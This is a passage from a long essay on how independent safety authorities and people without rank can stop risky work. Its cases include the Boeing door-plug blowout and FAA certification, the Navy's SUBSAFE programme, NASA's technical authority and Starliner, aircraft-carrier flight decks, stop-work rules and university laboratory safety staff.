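Seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so others could repair rivets, then closed it without refitting the bolts. Nobody made the required record of the removal, so no inspector knew that the plug needed checking. In 2025 the investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. They also criticised the FAA for not making sure that Boeing fixed repeated problems with how it removed parts.

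The FAA took over the final approval of every 737 MAX in 2019 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*), so delegation of the final check cannot explain this failure. The last official check on the Alaska aircraft was independent of Boeing's managers, budget and bonuses. It still failed to catch that the bolts were missing from a part of the fuselage that the cabin wall had since covered. Nobody had recorded the work, and a reviewer's independence from pressure could not make up for that.

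The FAA responded by limiting Boeing's 737 MAX production, at first to 38 aircraft a month. This gave the regulator power over output, which is what Boeing's managers most wanted to increase. By the summer of 2026, the FAA had raised the limit to 47.

The FAA has also returned the final check to Boeing in stages. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate, for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks, while FAA staff issued them in the other weeks (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, Boeing and FAA staff reported comparable findings about production quality. From 20 July 2026 the FAA allowed Boeing to issue the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

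Alternating weeks was a sensible test, since both groups were checking aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA would check similar aircraft the following week and would notice any leniency, so the results are weaker evidence of how they will behave when that comparison stops and a delivery is late. The FAA could maintain the comparison by certifying a small random share of aircraft itself.

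The FAA has kept tighter control over new designs. In August 2026 it approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the 737 MAX, after requiring changes to the flight-control software. The agency stated that its own staff had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other safety-critical matters (FAA, 2026). In October it also approved production of the larger MAX 10, after safety reviews that OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026) describes as extensive. Boeing has since started another 737 production line, but Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, report that the company must pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from that line.

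The FAA says returning the certificates frees its inspectors to watch earlier stages of production, including critical assembly work. An inspector there might see a missing bolt before a wall panel covers it.

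## Does an independent technical authority work?

In two of the cases so far, the manager who wanted to go ahead could also waive the rule that stood in the way. Lawrence Mulloy waived the launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters for six flights in a row, and a manager at an oil company could waive the standard that required his own team to burn off gas. An *independent technical authority* takes this power away from them. It is outside the programme, owns the technical requirements and alone may waive them. It also has its own funding, so the programme cannot weaken it by cutting its budget.

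At the invented bank, an independent technical authority would control the rule that every release needs a tested way to restore the old version. The head of payments would still decide which releases to build and how much to spend on them. If a release broke the rule, she could fix it, drop it or ask the authority for a waiver, but she could not approve the waiver herself. The authority's staff would decide whether the untested release was safe enough, and they would have nothing to gain from releasing it on Thursday.

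### How the US Navy divides power over submarines

The best-known example began with the loss of the American submarine *Thresher*, which sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint had probably burst and that the flooding had led to a loss of power. The crew then could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface.

According to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, the shipyard already knew that some of the *Thresher*'s pipe joints were substandard. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the yard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 14 per cent were below standard. If the untested joints were similar, the submarine sailed with more than 400 substandard joints.

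Within two months the Navy had created a safety programme called SUBSAFE. Its narrow aim is to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure the crew can surface if water gets in. It leaves most other dangers to other programmes, which keeps its requirements few enough to enforce strictly. Three groups share power over each submarine.

| Who | What they decide | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
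| Programme manager | Cost, schedule, and which of the acceptable designs to use | Use a design that the technical authority has not accepted |
| Technical authority | The requirements, and which designs meet them | Choose among acceptable designs for the programme |
| Safety and quality assurance office | Whether the evidence shows that the submarine meets the requirements | Change the requirements |

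SUBSAFE also requires every claim that a joint is sound to be backed by a record of a measurement, test or inspection that somebody else can verify. Without the record, the joint is uncertified, however good it may be. Workers who open a certified part must document the work and certify the part again.

Boeing also required a record when workers opened the door plug that later blew out, but nobody made one, so such a rule needs enforcement. The Navy audits each submarine before certifying it, and separately audits the shipyards, the suppliers and its own headquarters. According to Leveson, it tries to use these audits to learn and to avoid surprising people, so that they have less reason to hide problems.

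Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors, the Navy's nuclear propulsion office, in the late 1940s. It controls the Navy's reactors from design to disposal, including the training of the people who run them. The office develops the reactors and answers for their safety, rather than checking another organisation's programme. Its responsibilities have the force of law. Its director serves for eight years, and so has much less reason to leave a problem for a successor than the plant managers at Texas City, who stayed for about a year on average.

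The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared both programmes with NASA. It was impressed that leaders at Naval Reactors insisted on hearing minority opinions, and that managers had to examine a proposal critically themselves if nobody disagreed with it. Naval Reactors had also taught more than 5,000 people the lessons of the *Challenger* accident since 1996.

Both Navy programmes have good records, though one separates technical authority from programme management and the other combines them, so separation can't be the only way to make such an authority work. In both, a manager whose main concern is this year's schedule cannot waive a technical requirement.

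### What the submarine record can prove

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 21 more by 2026, but it has lost only one, the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had not certified the *Scorpion* under SUBSAFE, because it had put off much of the work so that the submarine could return to service sooner. Nobody knows for certain why it sank, so certification might not have saved it.

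The improvement is very unlikely to be luck. A stricter comparison uses only the years after the Second World War and leaves out the *Thresher*, because the Navy created SUBSAFE in response to that loss. That leaves two losses, the *Cochino* and the *Stickleback*, in about 17 years. At this lower rate, the Navy would have lost about seven submarines since 1963, and the chance of losing no more than one would be less than 1 per cent.

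It is much harder to show that SUBSAFE caused the improvement. Collisions sank at least six of the 16 submarines lost earlier, and better pipe joints would not have prevented those losses. Sonar, navigation and training have improved since then, and the fleet is smaller. Britain's navy, which SUBSAFE does not cover, last lost a submarine at sea in 1951, though it may have adopted similar practices. But the Soviet and Russian navies lost several nuclear submarines between 1970 and 2003, so modern technology alone was not enough to prevent losses.

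The audits have also missed serious problems. For more than thirty years, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified the results of strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. She pleaded guilty in 2021. Auditors had asked for verifiable records and received false ones, and a colleague at the foundry eventually noticed. None of the submarines sank, which suggests that some of the safety record is due to generous margins in the design.

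The record also doesn't cover everything that can destroy a submarine. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to the *Miami*, and the Navy scrapped it. SUBSAFE's requirements deal with flooding, so they offered little protection against the fire.

The best evidence for SUBSAFE is probably how closely it fits the faults it was meant to correct. The shipyard had evidence of bad joints on the *Thresher* and let the submarine sail. Under SUBSAFE, the same test results would block certification, and a programme manager in a hurry could not override that.

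### What NASA built after Columbia

The Board recommended a similar authority for the shuttle. It would set the technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also analyse hazards, check independently that each shuttle was ready to launch, and decide which events counted as anomalies. That last power would have mattered in January 1986, when Mulloy reported no anomalies after a flight that had eroded the O-rings. NASA headquarters would pay for the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

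In 2004 NASA made its chief engineer the independent technical authority. He delegated his power to senior engineers called technical warrant holders, each responsible for a system such as the shuttle or a subject such as structures. The warrant holders relied on other engineers, called "trusted agents", for much of the detailed work.

NASA soon replaced this arrangement. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, moved technical authority into the engineering organisations at NASA's centres, and the agency later settled on separate authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. Under the current rules, people who hold this authority get their funding independently of the programme they oversee. A programme manager who disagrees with them can appeal through successive levels of management, up to the administrator.

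The administrator is therefore above both sides, and he gave the authorities their power. In June 2006 NASA reviewed whether *Discovery* was ready to fly. Its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on the fuel tank. Griffin, the administrator, overrode them. He reasoned that the foam was a greater danger to the shuttle than to the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station if it damaged the heat shield. O'Connor and Scolese put their objections in writing but did not appeal, largely for the same reason. *Discovery* flew in July and returned safely.

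The safe return does not show that Griffin was right, just as earlier successful flights had not shown that the O-rings were safe. But NASA had improved on 1986 in one respect, because Griffin heard the objection, discussed it and publicly took responsibility, whereas the managers who launched *Challenger* never heard their engineers' objection. The authorities could reliably get an objection to the top of the agency, but they had no veto.

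### Simulating an authority's decline

NASA asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to help assess the 2004 version of its independent technical authority. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) analysed the authority as engineers would analyse equipment that might fail. They began with the hazard it was supposed to control: poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident. To prevent this, they said, NASA had to put safety first in technical decisions, leave those decisions to highly qualified experts, base them on credible analysis, and give people a way to raise and resolve disagreements.

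They then listed four ways in which the authority could fail:

- it approves something unsafe;
- it forbids something safe, which costs NASA a useful project and the authority some of its support;
- it takes so long to decide that its decisions have little effect and people stop supporting it;
- it decides well, but its decisions don't change how people design, build or operate the system.

Applying each of these to every NASA office involved in safety decisions produced about 250 risks. To find which mattered most, the researchers used a *system dynamics* model, a simulation in which quantities such as workload, experience and launch rate affect one another over time. One of the model's nine linked parts represented the authority.

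Several feedback loops drive the results. A run of successful launches raises expectations, so managers push for more launches. It also makes people complacent, and they spend less on safety. An accident may not follow for years, so the cuts seem harmless at first. Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, thought that something like this had happened after *Challenger*, as the protections NASA added gradually weakened.

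The authority's standing also reinforces itself. Excellent engineers want to join an office that people respect, and their work earns it more respect. But if good engineers leave, the work can get weaker and drive others away.

Overwork can start the decline. Suppose the authority receives 20 new problems a month and can investigate 20 properly, but one fix in twenty fails and comes back. Its backlog grows by one a month. If the staff hurry, they can close 22 a month, but now one fix in five fails. That sends 4.4 problems back each month, so the backlog grows faster, by 2.4 a month. These numbers are invented to illustrate a mechanism that Dulac and colleagues describe. They suggest sharing technical decisions among more people to avoid the bottleneck.

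The simulation was run 200 times, with the inputs that described the authority varied at random by up to 30 per cent in either direction. In more than three quarters of the runs, the authority's credibility rose quickly, declined slowly as people came to see safety as a solved problem, and then levelled off. Risk stayed low for a long time. In one typical run, a serious accident or incident came only after about 71 years, when the shuttles and their equipment were old.

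In the other runs, the authority rose quickly and then collapsed, and accidents became frequent. Managers responded by spending more on safety, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to do much good. It alone could grant waivers, a power meant to strengthen it, but its overwhelmed staff began issuing large numbers of them so that the shuttle could keep flying.

These results depend on the model's assumptions, so they should not be read as a three-in-four chance of success. Dulac and colleagues extended an earlier model, which drew on interviews, books and accident reports, using NASA's plan for the authority and their own experience at the agency. Nobody can directly measure an authority's credibility or prestige, so the researchers had to judge how strong those links were. They also used their judgement to choose the 30 per cent range, and a wider one might have given a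 different share of failures. An independent authority also reduced risk in an earlier version of the model, but that result mostly follows from the researchers' assumptions that the authority would bring better reporting, better safety reviews and more power for safety staff.

NASA funded part of the research, some of it through the programme that ran the authority. It also changed the design so soon that nobody could compare the simulation with longer-term results.

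The model is more useful for finding weak points. In the simulation, waivers piled up only once risk was already rising fast, so counting them would have given little warning. The number of problems under investigation rose earlier, and the researchers also suggested watching whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers. They also noticed a design flaw that is visible without a simulation. The warrant holders had their own budgets and managers, but they depended on analysis from trusted agents who also worked for the projects they were checking and so were not independent.

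### The Starliner flight

NASA's technical authorities were in place in June 2024, when astronauts Suni Williams and Butch Wilmore flew to the space station on the first crewed test of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Starliner was part of a programme in which NASA bought flights from companies that owned their spacecraft. In 2014 the agency had hired both Boeing and SpaceX so that it could still reach the station if one company's spacecraft was grounded.

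As Starliner approached the station, five of its thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The crew and Mission Control recovered four of them and docked. NASA had planned a mission of eight to fourteen days but extended it to 93 days while it studied the flight data and tested thrusters on the ground. NASA then brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

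An independent team investigated, and NASA published its report in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the section on NASA's organisation, which draws on 66 interviews with people from senior managers to line engineers. The report names three root causes:

- NASA's "hands-off" approach at the start of the programme left it without enough knowledge of the spacecraft;
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so the thrusters operated outside the conditions for which they had been qualified;
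- the programme's wish for two successful companies led it to accept more risk.

The lack of knowledge is the most serious of these for a technical authority, because it can't enforce even its own requirements if it doesn't know that a design breaks them. According to a passage of the report quoted in Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner*, the agreements prohibited NASA's teams from giving feedback during key phases of the design, or from insisting that Boeing resolve the feedback they did give. SpaceQ (2026) reproduces a finding that shows the consequence. NASA required the propulsion system to be able to survive two faults and still bring the capsule out of orbit. Starliner had not met this requirement since early in its development, and nobody identified the flaw until shortly before the crewed flight.

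*NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a report by NASA's Office of Inspector General, finds that the agency was overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience, and did not use its contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator.

Zimmerman argues instead that closer supervision punishes good companies along with bad ones, and that NASA should stop buying from Boeing. SpaceX worked under the same kind of contract and, by the inspector general's count, has completed 12 crewed missions, so light oversight does not always end badly. But NASA had to decide whether each capsule was fit to carry people before it had that record, and it could only do so by understanding both capsules.

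NASA knew about the thruster problem before the crewed flight. Thrusters had failed on both uncrewed test flights, and tests before the first of those flights had shown that they might overheat. The report says that NASA accepted this risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". NASA's rules require its technical authorities to agree to any risk to astronauts' lives, so they had presumably accepted it too. If so, the authorities shared the programme's mistake, and their independence made no difference.

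The report also describes how hard it was to disagree during the flight. Some people felt NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show it was safe. The engineers had made the same complaint before *Challenger*. Managers from the programme and Boeing presented data so optimistically that some interviewees saw it as lobbying. One compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill", and another recalled yelling in meetings. Technical teams also said they had too little time to analyse the data. These are people's memories of a stressful summer, but several interviewees mentioned, without being asked, how people had behaved in meetings.

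Much of the pressure came from the reasonable goal of having two providers, which at times overrode concerns about technical problems, according to Aerospace America. *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, told staff that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds". The Space Review adds that witnesses commonly believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months, or about two-thirds of the time, within six months of a planned launch date.

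It was also unclear who could decide. SpaceQ lists overlapping roles among the commercial crew programme, the space station programme and Boeing. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress and sat in on many of the meetings, blamed part of the confusion on NASA's failure to declare a mishap or a close call during the flight. A declaration would have given NASA's safety office responsibility for the investigation, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap, a delay the inspector general blamed on ambiguities in the agency's reporting rules. When a safety office can take charge only after a declaration, such a delay can keep it from taking charge until the emergency is over.

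Yet NASA made a cautious decision in the end. The Spokesman-Review reports that the panel commended it for putting the astronauts' safety first. The empty capsule landed safely, so the crew would probably have survived, but one of its thrusters failed on the way down. If the remaining thruster for the same control axis had also failed, anyone aboard would have died, according to the report.

It is hard to say how much credit the technical authorities deserve for that decision. Engineers' doubts had far more effect than they had for *Columbia*, and NASA spent the summer gathering evidence instead of relying on the record of earlier flights. But caution was also easier in 2024. The astronauts were safe on the station and SpaceX could bring them home, whereas *Columbia*'s crew had no other spacecraft at hand. NASA had taken risks to preserve a second provider, which would be less valuable if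 SpaceX were not already available as an alternative.

NASA has since become stricter about flying crews on Starliner. Isaacman said no crew would fly on it until engineers had understood and corrected the causes of the failures. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (September 2026) reported that astronauts would not board it again until 2028 because of further safety redesigns.

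### Delay, duplicated expertise and who feels responsible

Managers often object that an independent authority will slow them down. Sometimes it is meant to, since a delay to test more joints might have saved the *Thresher*. But Dulac and colleagues rightly treat slowness as a danger to the authority itself, because managers who wait months for routine waivers will look for ways round it. A narrow scope helps, as do limits the authority sets in advance, such as the minimum O-ring temperature that NASA lacked in 1986.

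An authority also has to duplicate some of the programme's expertise. Its engineers must understand a thruster well enough to disagree with the people who built it, and few engineers may be able to do this. NASA's use of trusted agents reduced the staff it needed but restored the dependence the authority was meant to remove. The shortage of engineers may be getting worse. In its 2025 report, the safety panel listed technical authority, along with workforce, budgets and contracts, among the connected causes of NASA's biggest challenges. According to SpaceQ, the panel also warned that budget cuts would reduce the agency's staff to its smallest size since 1960. With fewer engineers, NASA would find it harder to staff the authority without taking people away from solving the programme's problems.

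The hardest objection to answer is that managers may worry less about safety once somebody else is responsible for it. Pernell and colleagues thought this had happened when banks appointed chief risk officers. NASA's rules try to prevent it by stating that programme managers remain fully responsible for safety, but a manager can accept this and still assume that the technical authority will catch any mistakes. SUBSAFE puts more of the burden on the programme, which must produce the evidence before it can get a certificate. Naval Reactors largely avoids the problem, because the people who build the reactors have nobody else to rely on to make them safe. Nobody has measured whether managers in either programme take safety more seriously as a result.

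Separating the roles can distort the authority's judgement too. Its engineers get little credit for a successful launch and a lot of blame for approving one that kills people, so they have a reason to refuse even when the risk is worth taking. The programme manager has a reason to launch even when the risk is too great. An administrator who hears both sides can correct for these incentives, as Griffin believed he was doing in 2006, but only if they keep the right to overrule the authority.

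## When does authority without rank change what is done?

Few oversight bodies have their own rules, money and staff, as an independent technical authority does. But in some dangerous workplaces, people with very little rank stop the work or change how others do it, sometimes every day. Researchers have watched them on aircraft carriers, in a water company's repair crews and in university laboratories.

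### Who may stop the flight deck

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying *high-reliability organisations*, their name for organisations that do very dangerous work with few serious accidents. They looked at air traffic control, an electricity grid and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, where a crew of mostly young sailors launches and lands jets on a short, moving runway, close to fuel and live bombs.

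For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed two aircraft carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. Although a carrier has a steep hierarchy, flight operations were much looser than the constant series of orders and salutes they had expected. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flying at once if something is wrong, without asking a superior. Officers may criticise his judgement later, but they do not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him in public if he was right.

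This sailor lacks rank, but the Navy has given him a decision right. Chief petty officers, experienced specialists who rank below the officers, have influence because of what they know. About half the officers leave each year, and new ones learn their jobs from the chiefs. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the chiefs have real authority, because an officer who does not yet understand the work will usually take their advice. Officers from different units plan the next day's flying by arguing in person and by phone. Rochlin and colleagues say rank helps this informal process work, but a direct order settles the matter only in the rare case of deadlock.

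In a later article on the same research, La Porte and Consolini (1991) described how decisions follow rank in quiet periods but move to whoever has the relevant skill when many aircraft are taking off and landing. Weick and Roberts (1993) put more weight on attention, arguing that deck crews stay safe by constantly adjusting their actions to what the people around them are doing.

Before each landing on an aircraft carrier, the crew must set four engines that control the arresting cables to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship may listen as others read out the settings, and any listener can speak up about a wrong one. By April 1987, the *Enterprise* had recorded 250,000 landings, which needed about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one.

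The political scientist Paul Schulman (1993) found a different arrangement at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California. Departments such as operations, maintenance and engineering had to agree on many decisions, so each could in practice block the others. This led to a lot of argument, which Schulman thought protected the plant because no department's view of a problem went unchallenged. The plant's managers also could not waive the conditions of its federal licence.

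### Reliable people and unsafe systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. In these systems, parts affect one another in ways that nobody can foresee, which he called *interactive complexity*, and trouble in one part spreads quickly to the rest, which he called *tight coupling*. He thought these two properties require contradictory kinds of authority. People on the spot need to use their own judgement to handle surprises, but tight coupling requires central control because there is no time to correct a local mistake.

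The Berkeley group argued that long training and shared values let a sailor act alone in ways the captain would approve of. Scott Sagan tested this optimistic view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever exploded by accident, but he found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and someone had to drive on to the runway to stop them. Sagan concluded that a good record may owe a lot to luck. He also argued that the loyalty that makes people disciplined can lead them to hide mistakes from outsiders.

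*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the carriers were an easier case than the Berkeley group believed. Aircraft can circle or divert, so the system is not tightly coupled. In peacetime, a captain can cancel flying in bad weather without serious consequences. The junior sailors can also abort a landing but cannot order one.

Suppose an aborted landing costs $10,000 and a crash costs $50 million. Aborting then makes sense whenever the chance of a crash is above 1 in 5,000, so a nervous sailor is often right to stop a landing. If aborting cost $5 million, he should do it only if he thought the chance of a crash was above 1 in 10. Stopping a space shuttle launch was much more like the second case. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and at any time NASA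 had waivers for over 3,000 problems with them. NASA therefore could not let everyone who saw an unresolved problem stop a launch.

Their deeper objection is that the theory equates reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but reliable parts can still combine to cause an accident. As the *Mars Polar Lander* descended in 1999, its legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal. The software treated the signal as a landing, as it was designed to, and shut down the engines too early. Conversely, an operator who breaks a bad rule to prevent an accident is unreliable but safe. Checking that everyone does their job therefore misses dangers that arise from how the jobs interact, and a sailor who can see only his part of the deck may not notice them.

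Dulac and colleagues also say that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate, but give no figures. They cite the grounding of the *Enterprise* as a sign of what combat does to a crew. This is less convincing, since Rochlin and colleagues say the ship hit a rock off San Diego, perhaps partly because of a demanding exercise.

Rochlin and colleagues followed one aircraft carrier whose training the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, with visibly greater risk to people and equipment. A sailor could stop a landing, but apparently nobody aboard could postpone the exercise. The researchers call the Navy a "can-do" organisation that hates to admit it is not ready. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original research covered parts of larger organisations. We can therefore infer little from the freedom to object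 on a flight deck about the offices that decide where the ship goes.

### Why workers do not use the right to stop

People may not speak up even when they have a formal duty to do so. In 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese fisheries training ship, the *Ehime Maru*, killing nine people. A sonar operator and a technician had not questioned their commanding officer, although their job descriptions required it, according to an article in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2003).

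Many companies have a rule like the one on the flight deck, called *stop-work authority*, under which any worker may halt a job that seems unsafe. In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry about what helps and hinders its use. They concluded that the authority needs a supportive environment as well as willing workers. Workers might hold back because they feared how others would react, disagreed about the risk or worried about their jobs. A written policy helped a little because they could cite it.

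Stop-work policies can also work against the people they are meant to help. Companies often ask workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which makes it easier to blame them after an accident. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which fear of retaliation came up. Assertiveness training is a common remedy. It has made some people readier to challenge superiors during exercises, but there is no good evidence that the programmes that include it make work safer.

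*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) draws on three months of observation at a water company, where one of the researchers went out with six pipe-repair crews. The crews stopped work often. People who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, usually to a crew with better tools or more people. They called the dispatchers, explained what the job needed and drove to the next one. Nobody asked them to justify handing over a job, and new employees learned when to do it as part of learning the trade.

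Safety checklists had much less effect. All but one of the crews said that at least one checklist they had filled in that day contained items they could not comply with. Some ticked these items and others left them blank, but they all did the work in much the same way. A checklist requirement led a crew to stop only once, when a job turned out to be beside a railway line and the operator remembered, without opening the checklist, that it needed a rail observer.

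The crews asked whether stopping would lead to a better way of doing the job. A rail observer would make the job safer, so it made sense to wait for one. If no crew could follow a rule, stopping would achieve nothing because the next crew would face the same problem. Crews also tended to carry on if they had already dug a hole, if customers had no water, or if no replacement was available.

Havinga and colleagues counted any job that a crew did not finish as planned, and crews did not usually see these decisions as being about safety. The study therefore provides little evidence about stopping against a superior's wishes. But it suggests that companies could get more use out of stop-work authority by making stops less disruptive, for instance by keeping a better-equipped crew available. Limiting disruption also helps at Toyota, where a worker who pulls the cord gets help first and usually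 does not stop the line.

### What can go down the drain?

University safety staff have to influence people who greatly outrank them. Professors largely control their own laboratories, and outsiders often cannot follow the work. *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013) lists both, along with the decoupling of policy from practice, among the reasons laboratories tend to escape safety rules.

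An earlier paper, *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011), reports on six years of observation at an American university, called Eastern in the paper, which had more than 500 laboratories. In 1999 federal environmental inspectors recorded over 3,000 violations there in five days. Nearly all were minor, but the inspectors could not tell who was responsible for what. The university signed a legal agreement to build a management system, and its departments hired coordinators to inspect their laboratories.

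The coordinators had little rank or expertise, and the university's established specialists in radiation, chemicals and biological hazards mostly ignored them. The inspection checklist included the question "Are chemicals stored appropriately when not in use?" It did not define "appropriately" or specify whether "not in use" meant five minutes or a few hours, so almost any laboratory could claim to pass.

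When a researcher asked what could go down the drain, the coordinators consulted specialists, scientists, maintenance staff and one coordinator's spouse, and compared notes at weekly meetings, but nobody had a complete answer. Some scientists believed that equipment in the basement purified whatever they poured away. One old building once had a treatment plant, and some buildings from the 1960s had tanks that neutralised acid, but renovations had removed some of the tanks and disconnected others. Scientists who had moved to new buildings had kept the habit of pouring waste down the drain.

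The coordinators pushed for a sticker listing 11 categories of substances that people could pour away, to be placed above the sinks. Everything else would go into bottles for a waste contractor. The specialists objected that one list could not suit every laboratory and would create unnecessary waste. They were probably right, but the coordinators preferred a cautious rule that most people would follow. A sticker ranks low in the hierarchy of controls, but it was better than the old advice because anyone could see when somebody broke the rule.

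Huising and Silbey call this approach *relational regulation*. Staff accept that practice will never match the rules perfectly, and use their knowledge of people and buildings to keep it close. In the seventh year the inspectors returned and ended the legal agreement, though they acknowledged that the university did not always follow every rule. Their approval shows that the university could now find and deal with violations, but not that the laboratories had become less dangerous, since the university had no record of spills or toxic emissions before the system either.

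### Staff who carried the waste

A second study at Eastern comes closer to an experiment. *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) compared health physicists, who were responsible for radioactive materials, with biosafety officers, who were responsible for biological ones, in the 71 laboratories that both groups oversaw. Both had a legal mandate and professional qualifications, and both helped laboratories get the licences they needed. But the biosafety officers kept only the expert work, such as reviewing research plans, and left waste collection to contractors and the laboratories. The health physicists also did the menial jobs, such as collecting waste, delivering containers and sampling floors and sinks for contamination.

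These jobs brought the health physicists into each laboratory at least every two weeks, while the biosafety officers came about once a year. If a bad habit starts at a random time, a fortnightly visitor could see it after a week on average, and an annual visitor after six months. The health physicists also learned which laboratories were under pressure to publish and might make mistakes. The biosafety officers read the scientists' papers but knew less about their daily work. One biosafety officer told a student the wrong way to throw away a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material.

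The health physicists did favours too. The most senior of them once climbed into a ventilation room to change dirty filters, a job that had nothing to do with radiation. At a meeting about moving several laboratories, people spent 70 minutes on chemical and biological materials and learned they would have to hire expensive contractors. A health physicist promised that his group would pack and move the radioactive materials itself if researchers stopped using them two days before the move. He needed about five minutes, and got a schedule that let his group check everything for contamination. By contrast, a biosafety officer spent 90 minutes explaining the rules to the manager of a new institute, who left with a list of 19 things to do.

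The biosafety officers and the health physicists both resisted when the university asked them to write down their knowledge so that others could take over some of their work. Researchers then complained to managers about the biosafety officers' advice. The managers used the complaints to intervene, and the officers lost control over much of their work. Researchers also grumbled about the health physicists, calling them a "nuisance" and worse, but did not complain to managers about them.

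Friendlier laboratories are unlikely to be the only reason the health physicists did more, because the groups' founders had divided the work in these ways decades earlier, according to their own preferences. Huising also does not think the result is explained by differences in the materials. Radioactive contamination is usually easy to find with a Geiger counter, while some biological dangers are still poorly understood, which may make advice about them easier to dispute.

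A bigger problem is that she measured success mainly by complaints and by who kept control of their work, and a lenient inspector might also get few complaints. One health physicist said that when he fixed a problem on the spot, "there is no record, no one outside the laboratory knows". That kept researchers on his side but stopped the university from learning from the problem. The federal inspectors had raised the related concern that nobody had written down the methods that kept the laboratories compliant.

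### Presence, service and backing

This kind of authority depended on conditions that are hard to meet, and the first was time. Coordinators could trace the university's drains because they had few fixed duties: two inspections of each laboratory a year, a monthly meeting and an annual one. Huising and Silbey count this slack among the necessary conditions, along with light supervision and the prospect of outside inspection. The busy change boards in the FCA's study probably had no such slack.

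Reviewers can also make an objection easier to accept by helping with the work it creates. If a member of the bank's review board offers to write the missing rollback test, the head of payments may lose a day instead of a week. In Baker and colleagues' model, the shorter delay gives her less reason to break her promise. Help matters less on a flight deck, because the sailors who stop the work are also doing it. However, a reviewer who writes the test may later find it hard to criticise that test.

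People without rank also need someone with rank to support them when others push back. At the water company, an operator dismissed "zero harm" as a motto but said people took you seriously if you stopped work because you felt unsafe. The coordinators argued openly with the leaders of the university's safety office because their own departments supported them and everyone knew federal inspectors would return. The biosafety officers had a legal mandate, but managers sided with the researchers.

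The bank could create all three conditions by having its reviewers work alongside the payments team for part of each week and publicly supporting the first reviewer who delays a release. That would probably prevent many bad releases, because engineers would ask for advice before promising a date. But it might not stop the release that the head of payments cares about most. The stops and changes in these studies were mostly small, such as an aborted landing, a repair passed to another crew or a new rule for a sink, and senior people rarely had much to lose by accepting them.

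## Why can a valid decision fail to reach the running system?

An oversight body can have an undisputed right to decide, use it, and still leave the system running as before. In a large software system, somebody usually has to find the right programs among thousands, change them and check that the change worked. When a sailor suspends flying on an aircraft carrier, by contrast, the people who launch the aircraft are nearby and can stop at once. Decisions failed to change the running system in the cases of personal data at Facebook, welfare debts in Australia and branch accounts at the British Post Office, though the control loop failed at a different point each time.

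### Data that nobody could restrict

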